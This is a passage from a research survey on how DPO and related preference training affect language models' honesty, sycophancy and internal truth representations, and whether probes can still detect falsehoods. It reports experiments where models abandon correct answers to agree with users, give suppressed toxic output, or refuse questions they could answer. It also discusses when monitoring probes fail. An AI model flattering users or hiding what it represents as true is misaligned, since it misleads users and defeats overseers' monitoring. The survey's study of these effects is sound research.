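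Longer answers weaken the argument more. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If the answers first differ at position k, where the chosen answer has token a and the rejected one has token b, the earlier terms cancel and

log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) = (W_a − W_b)·h_k + R⁺ − R⁻

Here R⁺ and R⁻ are the log-probabilities of everything after position k in each answer. In the answers "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney, of course", the first three words contribute nothing to the difference, and the simple identity holds exactly at the fourth word, where the answers first differ. After that, the preceding text is different in each answer, so the model computes different embeddings and the sums over the vocabulary no longer cancel. In a pair of 200-token answers that differ from the first word, only one position has the simple form.

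For the same reason, the CHES score for likelihood displacement sums embeddings over whole answers. We therefore cannot tell from the derivation whether a single direction accounts for all of DPO's effects, and need experiments to find out.

### The evidence for one direction

Raina and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH and on OASST1, a set of conversations written by volunteers, with β = 1. For each held-out prompt, they subtracted the original model's final-layer embedding from the DPO model's, then averaged these shifts to get a vector v. The individual shifts pointed in similar directions to v, with cosine similarities of about 0.92 to 0.96, or angles of about 16 to 23 degrees.

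They also arranged the shifts as the columns of a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the shifts spread in each independent direction. The second singular value was usually less than a tenth of the first, so the shifts lay mostly along one direction. This concentration was greatest in the upper layers, from about layer 22 to layer 30.

Adding v to the original model's embeddings improved its alignment and toxicity scores up to a point, after which its replies drifted from the intended content. Subtracting v from the DPO model's embeddings almost restored the original behaviour, but this result adds less evidence than it appears to. If every shift is close to v, the subtraction gives nearly the original final embedding. The model predicts the next token from that embedding alone, and the team had frozen the token embeddings, so the model had to behave much like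 the original.

Part of the common shift may come from the choice of starting model. Llama 2 7B was pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so DPO had to train it to respond as an assistant, a change that applies to every prompt. A model that was already instruction-tuned, such as those in the study by Sinha and colleagues, would need less of this shift. Raina and colleagues did not measure the shifts that SFT or PPO would cause, so they cannot show that a dominant direction is specific to DPO.

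They summarise their view as DPO teaching a model to behave and not to believe. Their experiments support the claim about behaviour better than the claim about belief. They did not test the model's beliefs before and after training, and a shift in one direction could in principle change what a model represents as true.

### Earlier work on toxicity

The idea that DPO bypasses existing knowledge instead of erasing it comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They trained GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model from 2019, with DPO to prefer harmless continuations of Wikipedia sentences to toxic ones. The model's average toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

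Each neuron in the model has a key vector, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, which it adds to the embedding when it does. Some neurons had value vectors that made swear words and insults more likely. DPO barely changed these value vectors, and every group of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But DPO moved the embeddings that reached these neurons away from the neurons' key vectors, so the neurons activated less.

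This movement came from tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons were inactive on the test prompts, but in GPT-2 an inactive neuron still has a slightly negative activation. DPO had shifted their value vectors opposite to the overall movement, and the negative activations reversed the shift. Lee and colleagues then multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, so that the neurons activated more easily. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO.

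Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that this account was incomplete. They took four models before DPO and changed only the activations of chosen neurons, setting them to their values after DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.241, but changing the 256 most toxic neurons lowered it only to 0.488, about 3 per cent of the full effect. Across the four models, toxic neurons accounted for between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect.

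Much of the rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half moved the embedding away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. When Yang, Sondej and colleagues changed four large groups of neurons that each reduced toxicity, Llama's score fell to 0.278, close to DPO's own result.

The two studies are compatible. Forcing seven toxic neurons to activate is enough to make the model toxic again, but this does not mean DPO made the model safer mainly by making them less active. Neither study is about honesty, though both show that a model can stop producing a kind of output while still being able to produce it.

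### Reconciling the results

The steering-vector account makes a clear prediction about the probes in the study by Sinha and colleagues. Suppose DPO adds the same vector v to every embedding. Then

(x⁺ + v) − (x⁻ + v) = x⁺ − x⁻

and the probe sees exactly the same differences as before. Even if DPO adds more of v to some answers than to others, the differences change only along v. A new probe could ignore that one direction and keep the other 3,071 in Llama 3.2 3B.

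The unchanged AUROC in SmolLM3 fits this explanation, but the falls in Llama and Qwen do not, so they must come largely from changes outside any common direction. Even the results of Raina and colleagues include such changes, since a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 leaves 8 to 15 per cent of each shift's squared length outside v. DPO could therefore add one large shared shift, which the probes cannot detect, and smaller shifts that vary with the text and make the preference signal harder to detect.

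This reconciliation is plausible but untested. The two teams used different models and data. Raina and colleagues measured final-layer embeddings at the end of the prompt. The other team applied its probes at the end of the answer, and for DPO in Llama and Qwen the probes worked best in the middle layers.

Measurements of the weights support the idea that DPO makes small, widely spread changes, but not that the change has rank one. Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, trained Qwen3 4B on solutions to mathematics problems with LoRA. DPO's update was about 13 times smaller than SFT's and almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.06. It was also spread over more directions, with an average effective rank of 24.5 against about 16 for SFT. This does not refute Raina and colleagues, because a weight update with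 many directions can still produce one dominant shift in the embeddings if the embeddings it acts on have a lot in common.

Nikolich and colleagues also compared embeddings using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the same set of texts in the same way. CKA ignores rotations and constant shifts, so a steering vector alone would leave it at 1. It fell to about 0.45 in the later layers between the DPO model and a model trained with an offline version of GRPO. Because this score compares two trained models, it doesn't show how much DPO itself rearranged the embeddings, and the GRPO model may have moved further from the original. DPO left accuracy on school mathematics problems almost unchanged, at 94.2 per cent compared with 94.0 for the original model, while offline GRPO lowered it to 87.3.

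Differences in learning rate and training data also complicate these comparisons. DPO used a tenth of the other methods' learning rate and trained on about 1,800 pairs, while they trained on about 75,000 solutions. In separate SFT runs, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten rotated the weight update by more than 50 degrees. At DPO's learning rate, two SFT runs that differed only in their random seed produced functionally equivalent models, but their weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.07, so nearly perpendicular updates can have very similar effects.

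Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a reason why DPO might disturb a model less than SFT does. The chosen and rejected answers' gradients cancel where they overlap, and DPO's weighting leaves only some of the pairs to drive the update. In their experiments with GPT-2, DPO interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than SFT did. However, less of the gradient cancels when two answers differ in style, length and content than when they differ in one fact, so DPO could disturb the embeddings more on some datasets than on others.

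The claim that DPO leaves a model's conceptual structure intact still conflicts with the claim that it rotates shared features. A constant shift does not rotate features, and the evidence for rotation comes from crosscoders with doubtful thresholds. Researchers could test both claims on one pair of checkpoints by subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's embeddings at each layer, then checking whether the remaining changes reproduce the fall in AUROC.

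## What happens to the model's internal representation of truth

Training that makes a model less honest could erase its internal distinction between true and false, or it could change only the model's answers. Most of the evidence suggests that the distinction survives. Monitoring depends on this, because a probe can catch a false answer only if the embeddings still distinguish true from false. Sinha and colleagues used probes to compare six training methods, but the probes measured preference, so they can't show whether the distinction survives. The most detailed study of truth probes compares base models with finished chat models and does not isolate the effect of DPO. Another project isolates DPO but looked for signs of sycophancy instead of truth.

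### Lost information and moved information

A probe trained before fine-tuning can fail on the fine-tuned model because the embeddings no longer contain the information or because they encode it differently. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers and the old probe has weights w = (1, 0), so its output depends only on the first number.

| State of the model | True statements | False statements | Old probe's AUROC | New probe's AUROC |
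|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| After training, information moved | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| After training, information lost | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The old probe scores every statement zero in both of the last two rows. Only refitting, which means training a new probe on labelled embeddings from the new model, can distinguish the two rows. In the middle row, the new probe learns the weights (0, 1) and separates true statements from false ones perfectly, but no weights can do this in the bottom row.

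The corrective map in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* needs no labels, only the same texts run through both models. It restored the old probe in all nine cases of drift, but it had to stretch or skew the embeddings along roughly 16 to 64 directions as well as rotate them.

A refitted linear probe can still miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form or at a different layer. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reduces the risk of missing a layer by fitting a probe after each one and reporting the best result. The study fine-tuned models on sequences from an artificial grammar with some rules deleted, then tested whether the embeddings still encoded symbols that depended on those rules. It describes fine-tuning as suppressing behaviour quickly while representations drift slowly. If chat models follow the same pattern, a short DPO run could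 change a model's answers well before it changes what a probe can detect.

### Five kinds of truth and sycophantic answers

A probe can also fail because its training examples were too narrow. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well truth probes transfer between different kinds of statement. They used five kinds of truth:

- definitional, such as a triangle having three sides
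- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as an inference from two premises
- fictional, such as Frodo carrying the ring to Mordor
- ethical, such as whether it is wrong to mislead a jury

They also built a dataset of what they call sycophantic lying. They first asked the model multiple-choice science and mathematics questions without pressure, and treated its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a short biography of the user, an expert who favoured a particular answer. A case counted as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a case that used the same question and biography, but with the user favouring the model's original answer. Llama 3.3 70B switched 8.5 per cent of the time, and did so less often when it was confident or when its original answer was correct.

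Probes in this model had AUROCs above 0.95 when tested on the kind of example they were trained on. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic answers, barely above chance. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. The embeddings therefore contained a direction that worked for both sycophantic answers and plain facts, but training on plain facts alone did not find it.

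Ying and colleagues conclude that models represent truth along directions of varying generality. They found directions that worked across all the datasets, removed them from the embeddings, and trained new probes on each dataset separately. The new probes still worked on their own dataset but mostly failed on the others. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* likewise reports that its direction for sycophancy overlaps little with directions that earlier researchers linked to truthfulness.

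However, some of the "lies" may have been honest changes of mind. A model could reasonably treat a physics professor's answer as evidence, and if it came to represent that answer as true, a truth probe should not flag it. Wang, Li and colleagues found that a user's claimed expertise had a negligible effect on sycophancy, which makes this explanation less likely. But Yao and colleagues found that base models deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The high AUROC of probes trained on the sycophancy dataset doesn't establish that the model was lying, because such a probe could be detecting that the user disagrees with the model's usual answer.

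Another of the team's tests gives clearer evidence that truth can still be read from the model's internal representation when the model is under pressure to say something false. The researchers told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, then supplied true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because they went against what the user expected. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds of truth. Reversing its scores would give 0.72, so the probe had learned a good deal about literal truth, but with the sign flipped.

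### Why ordinary cosine similarity misleads

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of their weight vectors. They used Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which weights each dimension by how much the embeddings vary along it:

similarity = (w₁ · Σw₂) / √( (w₁ · Σw₁) × (w₂ · Σw₂) )

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test embeddings. Since w₁ · Σw₂ is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the formula gives the correlation between those scores on the test data.

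Suppose the two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3), and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine similarity of the weights is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, but the similarity weighted by variance is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The weights differ only in the second dimension, which varies much less than the first, so the probes rank most examples in a similar order.

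Real embeddings also vary much more along some dimensions than others. In Llama 3.3 70B, where each embedding has 8,192 numbers, the data varied mainly along fewer than 200 dimensions. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for ordinary cosine similarity.

Some of that success follows from the definition. One probe in each pair was trained on the test domain and was almost perfect there, so any probe with closely correlated scores had to do well too. Calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so a developer can't use it to predict performance on a kind of lie without labelled examples. The similarity is mainly useful for showing why the angle between two directions is a poor measure of embedding stability. The probes that Tsatsos tested still worked after the harmfulness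 direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees, and the feature rotation that Sinha and colleagues reported after DPO might be similarly harmless.

### What changes between base and chat models

In a test that excluded ethical statements, Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary truths transferred better to sycophantic answers in base models than in chat models. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their chat versions. A 3B Llama model showed the same pattern. In two pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the drop appeared only when the team penalised large probe weights more heavily, so the result depends partly on how the probe is trained.

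The base models' score of 0.74 was already too low for a reliable lie detector, and post-training lowered it further. Sycophantic answers became less like other falsehoods in the embeddings, but a probe trained directly on sycophantic answers from the 70B chat model could still identify them almost perfectly.

The team suggests that this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The causation could also run the other way, with training on agreeable answers changing the embeddings as a side effect. The comparison also doesn't show that DPO was responsible, because it covers all the training between the base model and the finished chat model, including SFT. A direct test would apply the same probes to SFT and DPO checkpoints from one training run, such as those released for Tülu 3.

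Simple factual knowledge seems to change much less. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* located this knowledge by giving a model a false statement and replacing one hidden embedding with the corresponding one from a true statement. If the replacement moved the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that position and layer carried relevant knowledge. The maps for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets.

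The researchers also swapped embeddings between the base and post-trained models. Base-model embeddings almost always worked in the post-trained model, but post-trained embeddings often failed in the base model. Post-training had apparently kept the old representations usable and added new ones. An SFT-only model gave similar maps, but it came from a different developer's training run than the full chat model, so the difference between them does not measure the effect of preference training.

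A readable truth direction may still have little influence on the model's answer. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama 3.1 8B's internal computation and measured the gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers to 1,024 factual questions. Directions specific to one dataset widened the gap by 0.05 on average, while the direction shared by all the datasets narrowed it by 0.07. These effects are small, changing the odds by 5 to 7 per cent. They suggest that the best direction for detecting many kinds of falsehood may not help the model answer truthfully.

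### An earlier claim that alignment causes dishonesty

*Dishonesty in Helpful and Harmless Alignment* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference training teaches models to lie when they refuse harmful requests. A model that says it "cannot" answer a question often can if the user rephrases the request, so the paper counts the refusal as a false statement about the model's abilities.

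Researchers measured honesty by giving each model factual statements, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They used the main direction of difference between the two sets of embeddings as an honesty vector. An answer's honesty score is how far its embeddings extend along this vector, averaged over layers. In Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, replies to harmful questions scored significantly lower than replies to ordinary ones, especially near the start, where refusals usually occur. The gap was smaller in Mistral, which had not been through RLHF.

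The same facts followed both instructions, so the vector captures the effect of the instruction rather than the difference between true and false statements. A refusal might score low because it resembles the model's response to being told to misbehave, or because it doesn't resemble a factual statement. "I cannot help with that" can also mean that the model is not permitted to help, in which case the refusal would be honest. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that readers may disagree about whether such refusals are dishonest.

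Adding the honesty vector to Llama 2 7B's embeddings raised its rate of harmful responses from 5 to 22 per cent but lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA from 32 to 27 per cent. A variant that calculated a new vector for each question raised harmful responses to 11 per cent and accuracy to 42 per cent. The link between honesty and harmfulness therefore depends on the vector.

The team also claimed that honesty and harmlessness conflict in the model's parameters. They identified the 1 per cent of parameters that mattered most for each and found very little overlap, while helpfulness and honesty shared many more. The training gradients for honesty and harmlessness also diverged in deeper layers. But low overlap suggests only that the two abilities are separate. They would conflict only if an update that improved one damaged the other.

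The paper's most relevant experiment compared SFT and DPO directly. Llama 2 7B was trained on HH, first with SFT and then with DPO, and its perplexity was measured on 306 true and 306 false statements. The experiment also tested a version of DPO with an added term that pulled embeddings in the direction of the honest instruction. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Training | Perplexity, true statements | Perplexity, false statements | TruthfulQA accuracy |
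|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.96 | 17.38 | 24.0% |
| DPO | 16.29 | 60.46 | 29.9% |
| DPO with honesty term | 20.21 | 84.97 | 30.9% |

DPO made true statements less likely, which the team interprets as a sign of dishonesty, but it made false statements less likely by a larger factor. The perplexity of false statements was 2.2 times that of true statements after SFT and 3.7 times after DPO, so the model distinguished them more clearly than before. The overall rise in perplexity could reflect a change in style, since HH trains a model to write conversational replies and the test used bare statements of fact.

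### Training one model to be sycophantic and back again

A series of blog posts describes a more direct experiment on how DPO affects the internal signs of sycophancy. One person ran the experiment on a single model, Qwen3 8B, and the results vary considerably between posts.

*I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic* first used SFT on 3,236 flattering or agreeable answers to make the model more sycophantic. It then used DPO on 3,074 pairs in which the honest answer was chosen and the sycophantic one rejected, with the sycophantic model as the reference. Later posts started from the same model and tried SimPO (*DPO Hides Sycophancy. SimPO Reorganizes It*), IPO (*Deeper Alignment Made a Worse Model*) and GRPO (*The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*).

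*Constitutional AI Beat Every Method I'd Tried* added two methods based on seven written principles, such as not changing an answer merely because the user disagrees. A 72-billion-parameter model rewrote the sycophantic model's answers to follow these principles. One method used the rewrites for SFT, and the other used them for DPO, with the original answers as the rejected ones. The table shows the overall sycophancy score, where lower is better, and how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user challenged it.

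| Model | Sycophancy score | Correct answers dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 0.256 | 25.9% |
| After sycophantic SFT | 0.467 | 60.0% |
| Then DPO | 0.268 | 26.4% |
| Then SimPO | 0.176 | 10.4% |
| Then IPO | 0.281 | 25.7% |
| Then GRPO | 0.169 | 8.2% |
| Then SFT on rewrites | 0.348 | 38.5% |
| Then DPO on rewrites | 0.166 | 14.6% |

The two DPO runs used the same beta, learning rate and number of epochs, so the improvement from 0.268 to 0.166 must come mainly from the preference pairs. The rewrites were somewhat longer than the original answers, and the same 72B model that wrote them also judged the results, so part of the improvement may reflect length or the judge model's preferences.

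Most methods also reduced accuracy on questions asked without pressure, even where they reduced sycophancy. Accuracy was 61.6 per cent in the original model, 57.7 after DPO, 55.8 after SimPO, 53.1 after GRPO and 46.6 after IPO.

### Whether the sycophantic direction survived

The author trained probes on the sycophantic model's embeddings at the end of each prompt to predict whether the model was about to give a sycophantic answer. The author then applied the probes unchanged to the other models to test whether the direction learned from the sycophantic model still worked. The table gives the transfer AUROC from four of the posts.

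| Model | SimPO post | IPO post | GRPO post | Final post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3 8B | 0.611 | – | – | 0.661 |
| DPO | 0.677 | 0.677 | 0.784 | – |
| SimPO | 0.503 | 0.429 | 0.676 | – |
| IPO | – | 0.365 | 0.538 | – |
| GRPO | – | – | 0.665 | 0.651 |
| SFT on rewrites | – | – | – | 0.738 |
| DPO on rewrites | – | – | – | 0.701 |

The SimPO post concluded that DPO suppressed sycophancy but left the model's internal sycophancy direction readable, and that this direction was no longer linearly detectable after SimPO. The later GRPO post probed six models together and found statistically significant transfer to SimPO (0.676, p = 0.025). DPO scored higher than SimPO in every comparison, so that ranking looks more reliable than the claim that SimPO removed the direction.

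New probes trained on each model's own embeddings show that the information had moved rather than disappeared. In the GRPO post, these probes averaged 0.733 for DPO and 0.753 for SimPO. GRPO came closest to losing the information, with an average of 0.541 and above-chance results at only 7 of 36 layers. But the final post, *My Best Alignment Fix Didn't Remove Sycophancy*, found above-chance results for GRPO at 32 layers, so the near-loss in GRPO did not hold up either.

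The author first suspected that DPO's reference model had preserved the old direction, since SimPO has no reference model. But IPO also uses one, and the old probe transferred to it worst of all. The author then proposed that the shape of the loss matters. DPO's gradient fades once a pair is well separated, so training can stop after a shallow change, while IPO keeps pushing towards a fixed margin. This is plausible because the IPO and DPO runs used the same pairs, beta, learning rate and number of epochs. SimPO's run had a lower learning rate and three epochs instead of one, so its difference from DPO is harder to attribute to the loss.

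The transfer test has a more basic problem, which is that the author labelled each model's prompts by that model's own answers, so the labels changed along with the embeddings. A probe that had learned only which questions are difficult would transfer well to a model that gave in on the same difficult questions and badly to one that gave in on others, even if the embeddings had not moved. The above-chance transfer to the original Qwen3 8B, which never had the sycophancy training, may partly reflect such features of the prompts. Scoring every model against one fixed set of labels would help separate changes in the embeddings from changes in the labels.

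A different test provides better evidence that DPO did not fully remove the model's learned sycophancy. When trained on sycophantic answers again, the DPO model was more sycophantic after 5 steps than the original model was after 50. The series reports this test only for DPO, so it does not show whether SimPO or GRPO would have removed more of the sycophancy.

Sycophancy was just as easy to detect in the embeddings of the model with the lowest sycophancy score. After DPO on the rewrites, a new probe reached 0.877 at its best layer, compared with 0.853 in the sycophantic model. With only 500 prompts, that difference could easily be chance, but DPO clearly caused no large loss of information. A model can therefore behave much more honestly while a probe can still predict from its embeddings when it will give a sycophantic answer.

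None of these probes tested whether the model still represented the correct answer as true. In one example, the sycophantic model agreed with a user that the tube connecting the mouth to the stomach is the pharynx. A probe could have predicted that the model would agree, but it would not have shown whether the model's embeddings still marked "oesophagus" as the right answer.

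## Ways to keep preference training honest

To prevent DPO from making a model less honest, developers can change the preference pairs, the loss or the way the model uses its hidden embeddings. The evidence is strongest for changing the pairs. In several experiments, DPO made models more truthful or more willing to admit their limits when the labels rewarded those qualities. A larger beta or a shorter training run also limits the damage but reduces the benefits of training.

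### Correcting labels that reward false answers

The most obvious fault in a preference pair is that the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026), Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers in a public preference dataset as factual or false. They also generated false versions of factual answers, and ended up with about 45,000 pairs.

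Their method, F-DPO, first swaps the labels of any pair in which only the chosen answer is false. It then demands a wider gap between true chosen answers and false rejected ones:

L = −E[ log σ( β · (m − λ·d) ) ]

Here m is the difference between the two answers' log-ratios, as in ordinary DPO. The number d is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is false, and 0 if both are factual or both are false. The team set λ to 100.

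The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The last three columns separate the effect of swapping labels from the effect of the wider gap.

| Model | Before training | DPO | DPO, labels swapped | DPO, wider gap | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
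| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Ordinary DPO made four of these five models less factual. Swapping the faulty labels, with the loss unchanged, made all four roughly as factual as they were originally, or more so. Much of the harm therefore came from the labels. The team also tested two smaller models. F-DPO improved Llama 3.2 1B but left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse, at 11.6 per cent compared with 9.8 before training.

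The wider gap keeps the gradient from shrinking. With β = 0.1, for example, ordinary DPO gives a pair a weight of only 0.1 once m reaches 22, but F-DPO still gives it a weight of more than 0.99. The wider gap also helps when the labels are wrong. If the chosen answer is false and nobody swaps the labels, the formula for d gives −1, so the pair gets almost no weight, as if the model had already learned it. This may be why the wider gap helped on its own.

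The experiment may exaggerate the harm from ordinary DPO. The team balanced the dataset across the possible combinations of true and false answers, so pairs that reward a false answer may be more common in it than in ordinary preference data. The team also used GPT-4o-mini both to label the training data and to grade the results, although its grades correlated well with human ones (0.8).

TruthfulQA scores do not depend on this judge. Qwen2.5 14B picked the correct answer to 50.0 per cent of questions before training, 47.2 per cent after DPO and 58.5 per cent after F-DPO. SFT lowered the score much more than DPO did, to 37.1 per cent. Chaduvula and colleagues report that F-DPO maintained or improved helpfulness in most models but slightly reduced it in Qwen3 8B, the model whose factuality improved most.

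### Ranking answers by factual accuracy

An earlier approach ranks answers by accuracy instead of human preference. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) had Llama models write several short biographies of each of 296 people. They split each biography into claims, used another model to check the claims against Wikipedia, and from each pair of biographies chose the one with the larger share of supported claims.

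After DPO on these preference pairs, Llama 2 7B made an average of 2.0 false claims per biography, down from 5.2 after SFT, while the number of correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1. The people in the test biographies did not appear in the training data. In a separate check on Llama 1, human raters found that the accuracy of its biographies rose from 58 to 85 per cent.

Tian and colleagues also tried a version that needs no reference text. They turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a model, and scored the claim by how often the most common answer appeared. They used the biographies with higher average scores as the chosen responses. This is closer to training for honesty because it rewards claims that the model consistently represents as true, but it would also reward confidently held misconceptions. False claims per Llama 2 biography fell to an average of 2.1, but correct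 claims also fell, to 11.3. Llama 1's answers to medical questions contained slightly more false claims than before.

The Wikipedia-checked pairs also changed the models' style. GPT-4 judged Llama 1's new answers less conversational than the SFT model's in 31 of 40 comparisons. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that DPO can also make answers much shorter in general, because leaving out doubtful statements can make an answer more accurate and the chosen answers therefore tend to be shorter. Matching the two answers for length reduces this problem, but it means discarding prompts that have no suitable pair.

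A single label for a whole answer is also imprecise. If a rejected biography contains nine true sentences and one false one, DPO trains the model against all ten. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence instead. Its loss counts only the true sentences in the chosen answer and the false ones in the rejected answer, so the model does not learn to avoid true statements that appear in a rejected answer. The method needs an annotator, usually another model, that can judge individual sentences reliably.

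### Pairs that discourage agreement under pressure

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to build preference pairs without checking any facts. The researcher asks the model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with pressure added. The model then trains on both answers as replies to the pressured prompt, with the neutral answer as the chosen one and the pressured answer as the rejected one. For example, it might learn to prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" after a user says they are fairly sure the capital of Australia is Sydney.

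Like the pressure test by Ren and colleagues, these pairs target honesty more directly than accuracy rankings do. However, a model that gives a false neutral answer will learn to defend it.

DPO can greatly reduce sycophancy when the labels target it. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, used DPO with β = 0.1 to reduce agreement with users' false beliefs, and ran a control with shuffled labels. Agreement fell from 28 to 2 per cent in Mistral 7B and from 52 to 28 per cent in Gemma 2 2B.

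Pandey also tested whether the models' embeddings still distinguished false claims from true ones after DPO. The probes separated prompts in which the user was wrong from prompts in which the user was right, and ordinary false statements from true ones. Transfer between the two tasks changed by no more than 0.05 AUROC after DPO. The embeddings apparently encoded the users' errors both before and after training, and DPO changed how the models used that information.

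To build such pairs, the developer must know which behaviour to target. If the risk comes from hidden differences between the models that wrote the answers, the developer can instead choose models with similar rates of sycophancy.

### Teaching a model to admit what it doesn't know

Training a model to say "I don't know" requires an estimate of what it knows. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions from Llama 2 Chat 13B. They used SFT, without preference pairs, to teach the model when to answer and when to decline. The simplest version trained it to answer if at least one of the ten attempts was correct. The "multisample" version kept all ten attempts as training examples but replaced the wrong ones with an admission of ignorance, so the mixture reflected how reliably the model knew each answer.

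The table shows the results on new trivia questions. "Appropriate" refusals are a percentage of the questions that neither the original model nor the trained model could answer correctly. "Unnecessary" refusals are a percentage of the questions that the original model answered correctly.

| Method | Appropriate refusals | Unnecessary refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.7 |
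| Instruction to admit ignorance | 33.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 |
| SFT, simplest version | 47.7 | 9.9 | 71.3 |
| SFT, answers with stated confidence in words | 58.9 | 10.7 | 73.3 |
| SFT, multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 68.9 |

The multisample model admitted ignorance most often, but it also refused the most questions that the original model could answer. On a second set of questions, its rate of unnecessary refusals rose to 24.4 per cent. GPT-4's ratings of its helpfulness on ordinary requests fell only slightly, from 8.62 to 8.56 out of 10. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), however, reports that SFT often generalised poorly, and uses reinforcement learning to teach refusals instead.

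Developers can also use the same estimates of what the model knows to build preference pairs. For questions the model can answer, the correct answer would be the chosen response and "I don't know" the rejected one. For questions it can't answer, "I don't know" would be chosen over a wrong guess. A dataset needs both types, because training only on the second would reward the model for saying "I don't know" to every question.

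*HonestLLM* used DPO to teach a broader kind of honesty. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 930 requests that a language model cannot properly fulfil on its own, such as looking up a live subscriber count or explaining how to charge a phone by photosynthesis. They trained in two stages, each with 1,000 pairs of answers. The first stage paired an answer that was honest about the problem with one that was not, and the second paired two honest answers, one more helpful than the other.

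The first stage left out pairs in which either answer scored highly overall, because the team expected pairs whose answers differed greatly in quality to be hard to learn from. The second stage used only pairs in which both answers scored well. The table shows the percentage of 120 test requests to which each model responded honestly, according to an AI judge.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
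|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 32.5 |
| First stage only | 62.5 | 58.3 |
| All pairs at once | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| First stage, then second | 91.7 | 85.8 |

Most of the gain did not depend on the order of training. For Mistral, training in two stages had an advantage of eight requests over training on all the pairs at once, which could be chance. General ability fell modestly on MT-Bench, from 7.7 to 7.3, while MMLU accuracy rose slightly, from 51.4 to 51.8 per cent.

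The second stage also carried a risk from likelihood displacement. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one refusal to another, the models refused less often. Training on pairs of honest answers might similarly have made dishonest answers more likely, but honesty rose by more than 27 points in both models. The honest answers differed in quality, which may have made them less alike than the pairs of refusals.

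A newer study suggests that contrasting better and worse answers in training helps a model learn when to abstain, though it did not test the answers the model writes. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) compares SFT and DPO for training Ministral 8B to tell better legal answers from worse ones, using the same data and training budget. On two test sets, the SFT model ranked 60.3 and 58.3 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 72.7 and 91.7 per cent for the DPO model. The test favours DPO because it scores a model by the difference between two answers' log-probabilities, which DPO trains directly and SFT does not.

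### A larger beta or less training

To change the preference pairs usefully, a developer has to know what is wrong with them. The developer can use a larger beta or a shorter training run without knowing this, but either one limits every change that the pairs would cause, including the useful ones.

The formula for the ideal DPO model shows the trade-off. Suppose raters give detailed answers 0.3 more reward than brief ones, and answers that agree with a false belief 0.1 more than corrections. Suppose also that the starting model gives detailed answers half the time and agrees 30 per cent of the time, and that the two qualities are independent. Training then multiplies the odds of detail by exp(0.3/β) and the odds of agreement by exp(0.1/β).

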